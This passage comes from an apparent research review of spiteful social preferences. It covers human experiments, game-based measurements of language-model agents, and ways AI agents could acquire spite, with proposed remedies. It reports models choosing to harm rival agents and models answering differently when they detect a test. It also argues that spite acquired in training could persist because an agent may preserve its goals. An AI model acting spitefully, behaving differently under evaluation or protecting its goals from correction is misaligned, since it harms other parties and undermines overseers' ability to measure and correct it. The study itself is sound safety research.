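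The fixed-weight model fitted only if the better-off students were spiteful and the others were not. Yet the same students showed no such spite when everybody had 25 tokens, so the spite would have to be a response to inequality. A more natural explanation may be that the better-off students enjoyed widening their lead. Their overuse barely reduced their own earnings but cost the worse-off students 13 per cent of theirs. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, enjoying a lead means a negative $\beta$, which they leave out.

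People who depend on a real common resource may have different preferences from students. Echeverry, Figueroa and Polanía-Reyes (2023), in *Structural Identification of Social Preferences*, estimated altruism, reciprocity and inequity aversion from a similar game with villagers who live off such a resource. They found that a preference for equality was widespread, and that the effects of fines and subsidies varied across types of people.

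### Paying to destroy other people's money

People may overuse a shared stock out of selfishness or spite, so some economists have removed the selfish motive by letting people destroy one another's money. If destroying a dollar costs $p$ dollars, anyone who does so has a weight of $-p$ or lower. In 2001, Zizzo and Oswald found that most of their participants paid to burn other people's winnings, at prices of up to a quarter of the amount burned. In 2009, Abbink and Sadrieh found a lot of destruction when participants could hide it behind random losses.

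Watson, Morgan and colleagues think such experiments exaggerate spite (*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, 2024). In several of them, including Abbink and Sadrieh's, harming the other person was free, so any negative weight on that person's payoff was enough to motivate harm. In most, participants could only do harm or do nothing, so someone who was bored, or who would have preferred to give, may have chosen harm because it was the only action available. Journals are also less likely to publish an experiment in which nobody does harm.

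Watson and colleagues therefore offered altruism and spite on the same terms. In an online game, 346 people first earned points, and each could then give up as many as 10 of them to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. Participants thought the partner was a person, but it was a program. Only 8.4 per cent lowered the score, while 66.5 per cent raised it and 25.1 per cent left it unchanged. The researchers had expected 10 to 40 per cent to be spiteful, based on earlier experiments.

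If giving up one point adds or removes three of a partner's points, people with a fixed weight on their partner's payoff destroy points when that weight is below $-\tfrac13$ and give points when it is above $\tfrac13$. Against an unknown partner, Levine's three types would have average weights of $-0.69$, $-0.22$ and 0.13, so 20 per cent of people should destroy points, 80 per cent should do nothing and nobody should give. Two thirds gave, so Levine's distribution does not carry over from bargaining to this game, although the model's structure might still fit with other numbers.

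Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have encouraged generosity. The first part resembled a game about trust, the instructions called the other person a "partner", and the average participant earned only 65 cents.

Other evidence also suggests that strong spite is uncommon. In 2019, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk sorted Swiss students into types by their choices in many small games. About a tenth disliked being behind enough to harm someone who was ahead, and the rest were altruistic to varying degrees.

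None of these experiments shows that people have weights negative enough to produce crowding on linear roads. That would take a weight below $-1$, meaning that a person would pay more than a dollar to destroy a dollar of someone else's money. Levine's model excludes such weights by assumption, the envy in Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot produce them, and in the burning games destroying a dollar costs much less than a dollar. On roads with the traffic engineers' standard cost curve, however, the threshold is $-\tfrac14$. Some participants went below that in the laboratory, but a new traffic pattern on two identical roads would require a majority of drivers to do so.

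### Spite, punishment or confusion?

A person who refuses 3 dollars in the ultimatum game may be spiteful, envious or angry at an unfair demand. The difference matters for a shared resource, because users who harm others as punishment stop when the others behave well, while users who put a fixed negative weight on others' payoffs do not.

Watson and colleagues define punishment as harm meant to change somebody's behaviour, and spite as harm that is an end in itself. They illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees mostly took away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so whenever the partner had more, however the partner had got it. People seem to fall in between, since they are more likely to harm high earners whose money might have come from luck or cheating than those who worked for it.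 In anonymous games played only once, harming the other person cannot change their behaviour, but participants may still bring habits from ordinary life, where punishment does have an effect.

Confusion is harder to rule out. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, 29 people lowered their partner's score. When they were asked afterwards what they had done, 13 gave no answer, 9 answered correctly and 7 answered incorrectly. Some may have been ashamed, and others may have misread the slider. The nine who knew what they had done and admitted it make up less than 3 per cent of all participants.

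Casari (2006) raised the same problem about the common-pool experiments he had run with Plott. In *Can genetic algorithms explain experimental anomalies?*, he replaced the people with simulated users who were identical and entirely selfish but had limited memories and learned by trial and error. The simulated users reproduced most of the patterns in the data.

Casari's *Does Bounded Rationality Lead to Individual Heterogeneity?* describes a related simulation in which eight identical firms competed in a market where the selfish equilibrium is 16 units each. Each firm could remember only six strategies at a time. Even after 300 rounds, the average outputs of the largest and smallest producers differed by about 11 units. When firms chose at random, the gap was only about 4 units, so noise alone does not explain the larger gap.

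An economist who saw these outputs might conclude that some firms were spiteful and others altruistic. If total output is at its equilibrium level and the highest and lowest outputs are equally far from 16, the firms' choices would correspond to weights between about $-0.05$ and 0.05. Such small weights produce a large gap in output because each one applies to the profits of seven competitors. In a large group, a slight error in someone's choices can therefore look like a social preference, so estimates close to zero are weak evidence of one. The simulations cast much less doubt on evidence such as refusals of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where the responder has only two options and can easily see what each one pays.

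*Understanding an Economic Dilemma* (Casari, 2002) presents social preferences and limited rationality as alternative explanations of the same experiments. Letting people pay to harm others at several prices would help to separate the two. Spiteful people should stop once the price exceeds the weight they place on the harm, whereas confused people should respond less consistently.

Critics also doubt that a person has stable weights to measure. Stakes seem to matter less than one might expect, since Fehr and Schmidt report that people still refuse low offers when the sums are rather high, though Levine warns that a linear model would not suit very large sums. Beliefs about other people have a modest effect. Watson and colleagues told some participants that earlier players had been altruistic and told others that earlier players had been spiteful. The two groups of participants differed by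 1.25 points on a scale from $-10$ to 10, and both were generous on average. The choice of game seems to have a much larger effect, since Levine's numbers predict the results of that experiment badly.

The setting can also hide spite completely. In one experiment that Levine discusses, nine buyers bid for an object worth 10 dollars to each of them and nothing to the seller. The price reached 9.95 or 10 dollars by the seventh round at the latest, just as it would with selfish buyers. Levine showed that spiteful buyers have no reason to bid differently, provided that the others' bids do not depend on their preferences and the seller always sells. A buyer who bids low does not prevent the sale, so the 10 dollars of value still go to somebody. If a bid of $x$ wins with probability $p$, a buyer with weight $r$ values it at

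$$10r+(1-r)\,p\,(10-x).$$

The first term is the same for every bid, and $1-r$ is positive, so the best bid is the one a selfish buyer would make. People who refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game could bid in this auction without revealing any spite.

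## Measuring the social preferences of language-model agents

Researchers have to infer from a language-model agent's choices what weight, if any, it gives to others' payoffs, and they have mostly used games from economics to do so. The agent's code doesn't specify this weight. The model learned from human writing and feedback, and a user then gives it a task in words.

### From a choice to a weight

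As in the money-burning experiments, the amount an agent will give up to harm another bounds the weight it places on the other's payoff. Giving up 1 unit to reduce another agent's payoff by 3 changes the objective by $-1-3r$, so an agent that makes this trade has a weight at or below $-\tfrac13$, and one that refuses has a weight at or above it. Testing trades at other ratios narrows the range. An agent that gives up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 3, but won't give up 1 to reduce it by 2, has a weight between $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac13$.

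Language models often give different answers to the same question, so fitting their choices also requires estimating how consistently the agent follows its objective. Under the usual rule, an agent makes a trade that improves its objective by $g$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-kg})$, where $k$ measures consistency. An agent with $r=-\tfrac12$ and $k=2$ accepts the 1-for-3 trade 73 per cent of the time, but so does one with $r=-\tfrac23$ and $k=1$. Adding a 1-for-1 trade distinguishes them, because the first agent would accept it 27 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent.

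The most popular test, the dictator game, cannot detect spite. One player divides a fixed sum with another who has no say, so each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar. Anyone who puts a fixed weight below 1 on the other's payoff therefore keeps everything, whether they are mildly altruistic, selfish or spiteful.

The SVO Slider Measure does include choices that can reveal a negative weight. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave its six questions to eight models. They used the probability that a model would choose each of the nine options per question to calculate a distribution over all 531,441 possible sets of answers. Every model's average score fell between about 8° and 37°, so none was competitive on average. An agent that was generous only when generosity cost it almost nothing would score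 roughly 8°. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier tests, also describes the SVO results as mostly prosocial.

### Estimates of envy and generosity

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion to about 120 dictator-game choices from each of nine language models. They print the estimates as logarithms and swap Fehr and Schmidt's two Greek letters. After converting the estimates back, the dislike of being behind ranges from 1.1 for OLMo 2 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, which would mean weights of $-0.52$ to $-0.77$ when behind. The dislike of being ahead is above 1 for every model except Maverick, where it is 0.17. Cook and colleagues quote human averages below 0.5 for both.

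No model gave up any of its own payoff to harm another player, although these numbers look like strong envy. A dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, which a selfish player would not do either. The envy estimate therefore depends on how rarely the models did this, given the assumed randomness in their choices. The estimate for dislike of being ahead is also imprecise, because an even split is the best choice for any value above 0.5. The method could not have detected a model that enjoyed being ahead, because that value would be negative and the method uses its logarithm. A tenth model, Gemma 3, always offered nothing and so has no estimate.

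*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Gemma model behaved quite differently in the ultimatum game. It estimates the model's dislike of being behind at 0.454 and its dislike of being ahead at 0.542, the reverse of the usual human order. But a player with the first value would refuse any offer below about 24 per cent, and the model accepted any positive offer, so its true dislike of being behind is probably closer to zero.

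Refusals are better evidence of a negative weight because a responder who refuses gives up its own share. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models how much they would offer and what minimum share they would accept, with 10 to 10,000 dollars at stake. Each model gave about 600 to 1,600 usable answers in each role. A responder with a minimum share of $m$ acts as if it had a fixed weight of $-m/(1-m)$, shown in the last column.

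| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −0.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | −0.88 |

The minimum share Mistral would accept suggests a weight close to $-1$, the point at which crowding becomes attractive on linear roads. But Mistral offered 62 per cent, whereas a spiteful proposer would offer no more than it needed to. As with Levine's human data, no fixed weight fits both proposing and responding. The models' explanations suggest that much of the generosity came from trying to avoid refusal. In one answer, Mistral advised a person to keep 1 dollar out of 10 so that the other side would accept.

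### Choices that look like spite

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *neuralFOMO*, where eight models chose how many points they and another model would get. In each three-turn conversation, the model chose an option, was told whether it was ahead or behind, and finally was told what the other model had supposedly chosen. There were 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables. The first table is below, with the fixed weights at which each option is best.

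| Own points | Other model's points | Best if $r$ is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | −0.2 or higher |
| 4 | 2 | between −1 and −0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | exactly −1 |
| −3 | −5 | −1 or lower |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the second option, giving up 1 point to take 5 from the other model. They also always chose the second option in another table, where its payoffs were 4 and 1. If their weights on the other model's points were fixed, these choices would place those weights between $-0.67$ and $-0.2$.

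Envy explains these choices equally well. The first option leaves the model behind and the second puts it ahead, so a model that disliked being behind, and nothing else, would also choose the second. The instructions may also have encouraged these choices, since they described the exercise as an evaluation scored out of 100 and told the model whether its rival was winning.

Some choices were more destructive. Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that lowered its own score and lowered the other model's score even more. After seeing an aggressive move, Qwen3 30B switched from an option worth 5 points to one worth 1, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as spite. But that option is best only at a weight of exactly $-1$, where only the model's lead matters and an option worth 4 points would be equally good. A mistake or retaliation seems at least as likely as spite.

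In a third table, one DeepSeek model chose to lose 3 points while its opponent lost 4, although it could have gained 1 while its opponent lost 2. A player would give up 4 points to reduce its opponent's score by 2 only if it put a weight of $-2$ or lower on that score. But the model's explanation mistakenly described the result as a one-point lead for its opponent, when the model itself was ahead by one. Anyone who fitted a weight to this choice without reading the explanation would have mistaken an arithmetic error for a social preference.

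Models may also harm others to enforce a norm. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models could pay to punish unfair divisions. Their punishment rate rose sharply when the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the division became more unequal. A fixed negative weight on the other player's payoff would not produce that jump. The models also punished more often than people did and responded less to the cost of punishing.

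### Wording, opponents and personas

Small changes to the instructions can move a model from one end of these scales to the other. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout recommended giving away about 1 per cent when advising the player who divided the money, but gave about 45 per cent when playing that role itself. Presenting the same problem as a currency exchange also made models more self-interested.

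A model's choices also depend on whom it is told it is playing against. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92 per cent of 10 dollars when it played for itself, and about 20 per cent when it advised a human. As a responder, the smaller Llama model usually demanded at least half, but it accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of AI users changed how much models trusted those users and how much money the models sent them.

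Slider scores shifted even when the payoffs stayed the same. Saponara and colleagues listed the nine options in reverse order, which lowered the average score. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict a participant's choice instead of choosing for itself, its score rose from the self-interested range to the prosocial range.

Explicit instructions have more predictable effects. Saponara and colleagues gave models the slider answers of real people and told them to act accordingly in a growing-pot game like the one Levine used. Models given more prosocial profiles took the pot less often, except at the last step of one version, where passing left both players with nothing. When models played without a profile, their own slider scores did not explain their choices. A model can therefore act out a preference on request even if it has no stable preference of its own.

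These experiments rarely give agents spiteful profiles. *General Social Agents* (2025) replays six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games and varies the weight its agents place on efficiency, self-interest and inequality. Prompts for competitiveness date back at least to 2023, when *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* tested them on GPT models in economic games.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) came closest to instructing agents in a shared-resource game to be spiteful. They gave three models 24 personas, some of which valued a large gap between the players' payoffs. When the instructions made the gap the only goal, the gap weight estimated from the models' choices was $-0.99$, where $-1$ is the strongest possible preference for a gap. When the gap was meant to get half the weight, the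 average estimate in the games was only $-0.27$.

Valuing a gap is not quite the same as spite. An agent that cares equally about its own payoff and the size of the gap has $r=-0.5$ when it is ahead. When it is behind, the formula, read literally, makes it care only about the other player's payoff, because the gap grows as the other player gets further ahead. The formula's separate weight on the other player's payoff also cannot be negative, so the formula cannot represent an agent that is spiteful regardless of who is ahead.

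### Roads

Researchers have also put groups of language-model agents into congestion games, usually with instructions to pursue their own interest. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two routes on each of 20 simulated days, and each tried to minimise its own travel time. On the first day, all 40 took the route that was faster when empty. Some then switched, and traffic soon settled with equal travel times on the two routes, as it would at a selfish equilibrium.

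*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) uses 18 agents and copies an earlier experiment with people. In the simpler of its two networks, the routes are symmetrical, so nine agents take each at equilibrium. Sample rounds show splits of 13–5, 12–6, 11–7 and, in one case, 17–1. These uneven splits could come from spite, which produces crowding on two identical roads. They could also come from selfish agents all reacting at once to the previous round, which makes traffic flip between the roads. Telling the two apart requires several consecutive rounds, since spiteful agents would stay on the crowded road.

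### A crowded bar

Attendance games offer a more sensitive test. In the El Farol game, people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the classic result for simple forecasting agents, whose attendance averages close to capacity but fluctuates widely.

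*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives language-model agents a version with specific payoffs. Staying at home earns 1. Going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70 per cent of the agents attend, and $-2$ otherwise.

With 20 selfish agents, exactly 13 attend at a pure equilibrium. A fourteenth would lose 3 by going, but would also take 12 from each of the 13 already there, or 156 in total. An agent with a fixed weight on each of the others therefore goes if

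$$r<-\frac{3}{156}\approx-0.02.$$

If all 20 agents are even that slightly spiteful, the only pure equilibria have 14 at the bar, and the group's total earnings fall from 137 to $-22$. A fifteenth agent stays at home because the bar is already overcrowded.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) found attendance just above capacity with 20 agents, according to the summary in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). The agents could talk, formed social groups and developed a wish to attend without being prompted to. The result is not enough to infer spite, because agents that enjoy company or forecast badly can also overfill a bar.

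### A shared fishery

The best-known test of how language models manage a shared resource is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without communication. After each of 12 rounds, the remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 units. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each in every round, but if each takes 20, nothing is left after the first round.

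Suppose four agents always take 10. A selfish fifth agent should also take 10 until the last round and then take the remaining 60. Each extra round that the stock survives gives this agent 10 and the others 40 between them, so if its weight on their harvest is below $-\tfrac14$, it would rather take the 60 at once and destroy the stock. A shortsighted agent would do the same without any spite. We cannot tell from the collapse alone which kind of agent caused it, but shortsightedness is the more natural explanation because GovSim instructs its agents to maximise their own long-run harvest.

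A successor to GovSim lets five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. In some settings, the fishery cannot support all five. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that agents readily drafted rules to remove a member but almost never passed them, even when removing one would have saved the rest. A selfish agent would vote to remove someone else, and a spiteful one would be even more eager to, so these votes are evidence against spite. However, steering changed the agents' willingness to make such sacrifices.

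Competitive agents may have appeared in one other shared-resource game. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), players with assigned SVO angles trade resources and jointly maintain a Mars settlement. Pro-self players asked for more than they offered far more often than prosocial players did. "Pro-self" usually covers both selfish and competitive people, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a negative weight.

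### Does a measured weight predict behaviour?

Abels and colleagues tested this without personas. They gave the three models fifteen sets of questions about money and the environment, including SVO allocations, and then had them play three games, one of which was a two-player harvest from a common stock. They planned 1,400 runs per model for each game with each persona and with no persona, and each run could last up to five rounds.

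In their questionnaire answers, all three models weighted the other player's payoff about as much as their own ($r\approx1$). In the games, the estimated weight was close to zero, meaning that they played nearly selfishly. They earned more for themselves than the questionnaire weights predicted, even in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

Behaviour in one game was a better predictor of behaviour in another. But in each game the model played with a script whose rule it knew, so these results do not show which equilibrium several models would reach together.

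Part of the gap between how models answer questions and how they play games may come from recall. When asked to explain its offer of 40 per cent in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Phi 4 referred to research showing that people commonly accept such offers. That is true of the ultimatum game, but in this dictator game a refusal would have left Phi 4 with the whole sum. Gemma 3 made the same mistake while offering almost nothing. Both models seem to have confused the game with the better-known ultimatum game. Other models may misunderstand the rules. In Saponara and colleagues' study, three of the eight models passed a comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time.

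Models may also answer differently if they can tell that someone is testing them. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone might judge its answers. Many prompts in this field reveal the test, for example by telling the model that it is taking part in a behavioural experiment.

A model may rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did not reliably produce better work when offered outcomes they had seemed to prefer in paired choices. A model's stated dislike of a rival's success is therefore weak evidence of spite.

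The choice of formula also affects which preferences are detected. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) notes that if a formula has no separate term for altruism, concern for others shows up as a dislike of inequality. Spite could be hidden in the same way, since neither Cook and colleagues' estimates nor Abels and colleagues' altruism term can be negative.

Even an accurate weight from a two-player test does not show whether a model applies that weight to each other player or to their average payoff, which matters in larger groups. Suppose a model has $r=-0.2$ towards a single opponent. In the 20-agent bar game, it would overfill the bar if this weight applied to each of the other 19 agents, since the threshold is about $-0.02$. If the weight applied to their average payoff, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, the threshold would be about $-0.37$ and the model would stay at home. The slider measure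 would also give weights of $-0.02$ and $-0.37$ the same score.

No known study has measured a negative weight on others' payoffs in a language model and then observed which equilibrium a group of such agents reached. To do so, researchers would have to test whether the model chooses to harm others, varying the number of victims and how much of its own payoff it must give up. They would then have to run the same group of agents on a congested resource from several starting points.

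## How artificial agents could acquire negative weights, and how to prevent it

The simplest way to make an agent spiteful is to reward it for beating others. If each of $n$ agents receives its own score minus the average score of the others, agent $i$ maximises

$$x_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j,$$

which puts a weight of $r=-1/(n-1)$ on each other agent's score. Subtracting the average of all the scores, including the agent's own, gives the same weight, because it only multiplies the objective by a constant.

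The weight is $-1$ with two agents and only $-0.01$ with 101, but the weights on all the others always add up to $-1$. In a harvest game with $n$ users, where each unit is worth 12 minus the total harvest, users with a common weight $r$ each take

$$\frac{12}{n+1+r(n-1)}.$$

With the relative reward, each user harvests $12/n$, so the total harvest is 12 and every unit is worthless, whatever the number of users. The same reward can do less harm on roads. Ten drivers with this reward have a weight of $-\tfrac19$, and they still split evenly between two identical roads with linear costs, because crowding becomes attractive only when the weight is below $-1$.

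### Tournaments and rankings

Rankings also reward harm, though no single weight on opponents' points describes the incentive. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which people submit strategies for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy plays every other, and the organisers reward those ranked highest. Suppose a player can sometimes take 100 points from its opponent without losing any itself and without the opponent noticing. A player that cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about rank always will, since the opponent may drop below it, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

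How much an entrant gains by harming an opponent depends on which opponent it harms. If there are only two entrants, one's loss is the other's gain, but among many, a randomly chosen opponent is rarely a close rival, so harming it helps little. If only two of the many can realistically win and they can recognise each other, however, the games between them are effectively two-player contests again. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in existing prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt one another without losing much themselves, and expects more of it in complex games.

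His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. Entrants then don't compete for rank with their opponents, so they have no incentive to harm them. The split provides less information, because with 40 entrants each strategy meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Spectators could also merge the two rankings or rerun the tournament with everybody in one group, and if the unofficial ranking brings prestige, entrants have a reason to be spiteful again. The organisers could publish ranks without scores, but then nobody could tell whether a winner was far ahead.

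Vehicles on one road network cannot avoid their rivals so easily. A designer could run a separate copy of the network for each candidate, with the same set of other vehicles in each copy, and compare the candidates' results. This takes one simulation per candidate, but no candidate can gain by delaying the traffic around it.

### When a reputation for spite pays

An agent can gain from spite even if nobody rewards it for beating others. In the two-user harvest game, a user with $r=-0.5$ wants to take more than a selfish one would. A selfish partner who knows this does best by taking 3.43 instead of 4. The spiteful user then takes 5.14 and earns 17.6 instead of 16. At $r=-1$ it takes 6 and earns 18, the most it could earn through any commitment, while the partner's earnings fall to 9.

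The table shows what a user earns when both users know each other's weights.

| User's weight $r$ | Against a selfish partner | Against a partner with $r=-\tfrac13$ | Against a partner with the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 12.96 | 16 |
| −1/3 | 17.28 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| −1/2 | 17.63 | 13.39 | 11.52 |
| −1 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Suppose two companies each build one of the agents that share the resource. A company that expects its rival's agent to be selfish does best by giving its own agent a weight of $-1$, but if both companies do this, they earn nothing. If both choose $-\tfrac13$, neither can gain by changing its own agent's weight, but each earns 13.5, less than if both agents were selfish.

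Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews evolutionary models that lead to the same number. Players inherit a weight, play the equilibrium that follows from it, and become more common if they earn more. In one family of games, a player who does $x$ while the other does $y$ earns $(m+ky)x-x^2$, and the stable weight is $k/(2-k)$. The harvest game has $m=12$ and $k=-1$, which gives $-\tfrac13$. In general, the stable weight is negative when actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, the other's best response is to do less. It is positive when they are strategic complements, as in teamwork, where one player's effort makes the other's more productive. Actions in shared-resource games are usually strategic substitutes.

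*Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) simulates this process in a population of 5,000, whose members meet in small groups and contribute to a shared good. When one member's effort could fairly easily replace another's, pairs evolved a weight of about $-0.25$. When efforts complemented each other, the weight rose to about 0.17. When efforts were very easy to replace, the population first moved to a strongly negative weight and then split into types with different weights, so its average weight would describe few of its members.

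Cheikbossian and Peña conclude that larger groups bring preferences closer to selfishness. The weight on each other member does move closer to zero, but the effect on behaviour can still grow. In one of their settings, the weight in groups of four settles near $-0.20$, and by their formulas members contribute about 15 per cent of what selfish members would. In groups of ten, the stable weight would be only $-0.07$, but contributions would fall to about 12 per cent of the selfish level because the weight applies to nine people.

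### What the advantage depends on

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, looked for general conditions under which spiteful players get higher payoffs than selfish ones. Their spiteful players care about their own payoff and its ratio to the average. In games with strategic substitutes, a single spiteful player gets a higher payoff than the selfish players if two main conditions hold. Each player's action must affect the others' payoffs in a consistent direction, and the game must have no equilibrium in which identical players act differently when all players are selfish.

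Many congestion games, including the one with two selfish drivers and two roads, fail the second condition. To show why the condition matters, Koçkesen and colleagues use a game in which two players can each yield or push. If both yield, each gets 10. If both push, each gets 1. If only one pushes, that player gets 15 and the other gets 5. In one equilibrium, the selfish player pushes and the spiteful one yields, because pushing too would leave it with 1 instead of 5.

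Spite can also fail because the victims have no better response than to stay where they are. In the junction game, one agent with $r=-2$ among nine selfish ones takes the priority road to block the side road. It loses 12.5 and each of the others loses 1, but none of them moves, so the spiteful agent gets nothing in return.

Koçkesen and colleagues find an advantage for spite with strategic complements too, while Alger finds that complements favour altruism. The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. In Alger's game with $m=10$ and $k=\tfrac12$, two selfish players earn 44.4 each. If one of them has $r=-0.5$ instead, it earns 43.1 and its partner earns 41.6. The spiteful player therefore wins a contest between just those two players, but in a large population of selfish pairs it falls behind the average of about 44.4.

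All these results assume that players can see one another's preferences. If the selfish user in the harvest game does not know that its partner has $r=-0.5$, it keeps taking 4. The partner takes 5 and earns 15, less than the 16 it would have earned by being selfish. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a wide range of games of this type, but only selfish preferences are stable when players cannot observe each other's.

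An artificial agent's objective may be easier for others to learn than a person's, since its developer can publish it. Koçkesen and colleagues show that in a duopoly like the harvest game, an owner who can publicly fix the contract of the manager who chooses output will always include some reward for relative profit. A company that publishes its software's objective would have a similar incentive to make that objective spiteful.

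A selfish user can defend itself by ignoring its partner's announced weight. If it always takes 4, a spiteful partner earns 15 whether or not its spite is known. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added such fixed strategies to the evolutionary model, and spite was no longer the only stable outcome. If working out a best response reduced fitness even slightly more than repeating a fixed action, the only stable strategy was to play the selfish equilibrium every time.

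Spite became stable again when agents had to play several games and were penalized for each separate action they learned, because one general weight incurred a smaller penalty than a list of actions. In one set of simulations, agents played a strongly competitive game and a weakly cooperative one. Once the competitive game made up about a tenth of play, the population became almost as spiteful as it would have with far more competition. DiGiovanni and colleagues had set the penalty high enough to produce general preferences, so the simulations provide little evidence about how likely this is. They do suggest that a few competitive tasks could affect how an agent behaves in all its other tasks.

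### Selection in small populations

Hidden spite can spread too if agents survive by outperforming a few others. The user who secretly takes 5 while its partner takes 4 earns 15 and the partner earns 12, so a process that keeps the higher earner of the two will keep the spiteful one.

Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* argues that firms that maximise profit are not necessarily the best able to survive, because a firm with market power can give up some profit and hurt its competitors more than itself. Schaffer's earlier *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* found that this kind of spite is strongest in small populations.

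The harvest game illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose $M$ users meet in every possible pair, and a selection process copies the user with the highest average earnings. Taking a point from one opponent lowers the other users' average by $1/(M-1)$ points. The process therefore favours the harvest that users with $r=-1/(M-1)$ would choose, whether or not any user wants to do harm.

| Population | Weight the users act as if they had | Harvest per user | Earnings per user |
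|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 4.36 | 14.3 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 4.15 | 15.3 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 4.01 | 15.9 |

A large population does not prevent negative weights if each agent has to beat only its current opponent. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, showed that spite can evolve when selection depends on these local outcomes rather than the state of the whole population. In the harvest game, copying the winner of each pair amounts to a weight of $-1$ at any population size. A large population also does not help if all its members share one stock, because each agent's harvesting then affects all its rivals at once. The harvest becomes worthless, as it does with the relative reward.

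### Competitive training and human examples

An agent that behaves spitefully because training rewarded it may or may not want to do harm. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) is about agents that do. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some circumstances, wants to frustrate what other agents want as an end in itself. This definition covers revenge and hostility towards one group as well as a fixed negative $r$, but excludes an agent that punishes others only to deter them. Whether an agent wants to do harm matters because it may try to preserve its goals, so spite acquired in training could outlast the competition that produced it.

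An artificial agent could become spiteful because spite works as a commitment or directly raises its score, as described above. It could also learn spite by imitation. If an agent learns from people who retaliate even when it does them no good, wanting revenge is a simple way to reproduce their behaviour. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, and an agent could copy that mistake.

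The fourth route is incorrect generalisation from training. Suppose several agents keep to fair shares of a fishery because each threatens to destroy the stock if anybody cheats. Nobody cheats, so no agent carries out the threat, and training never corrects its severity. An agent might then destroy the stock the first time another takes too much, even if the other did so by mistake.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Macé and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent acquired negative weights. They think unconditional spite is rare in people but the wish to punish wrongdoers is very common. This fits the rarity of spite in Watson and colleagues' online game and the mostly prosocial answers of language models. An agent that learns from human data is therefore more likely to acquire a preference for retaliation than a fixed negative weight.

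### Scoring agents on their own results

Scoring each agent only on its own results removes the source of the $-1/(n-1)$ weight, and Macé and colleagues recommend selecting models this way. The selection rule also matters. Keeping the ten best of a hundred agents ranks them against each other even if each score is absolute, so an agent can still survive by lowering the others' scores. Keeping every agent that reaches a fixed score avoids this, as does comparing only agents that never interact.

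Rewarding an agent for its absolute score can still favour spite if opponents can observe the agent and adapt to it during training, because a known commitment to spite can raise the agent's own earnings. In the harvest game, an agent known to have $r=-0.5$ earns an absolute score of 17.6. Hiding the agent's objective from rivals would remove this advantage, but the developer or a regulator would still need to see the objective to check it for spite.

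### Changing what agents train on

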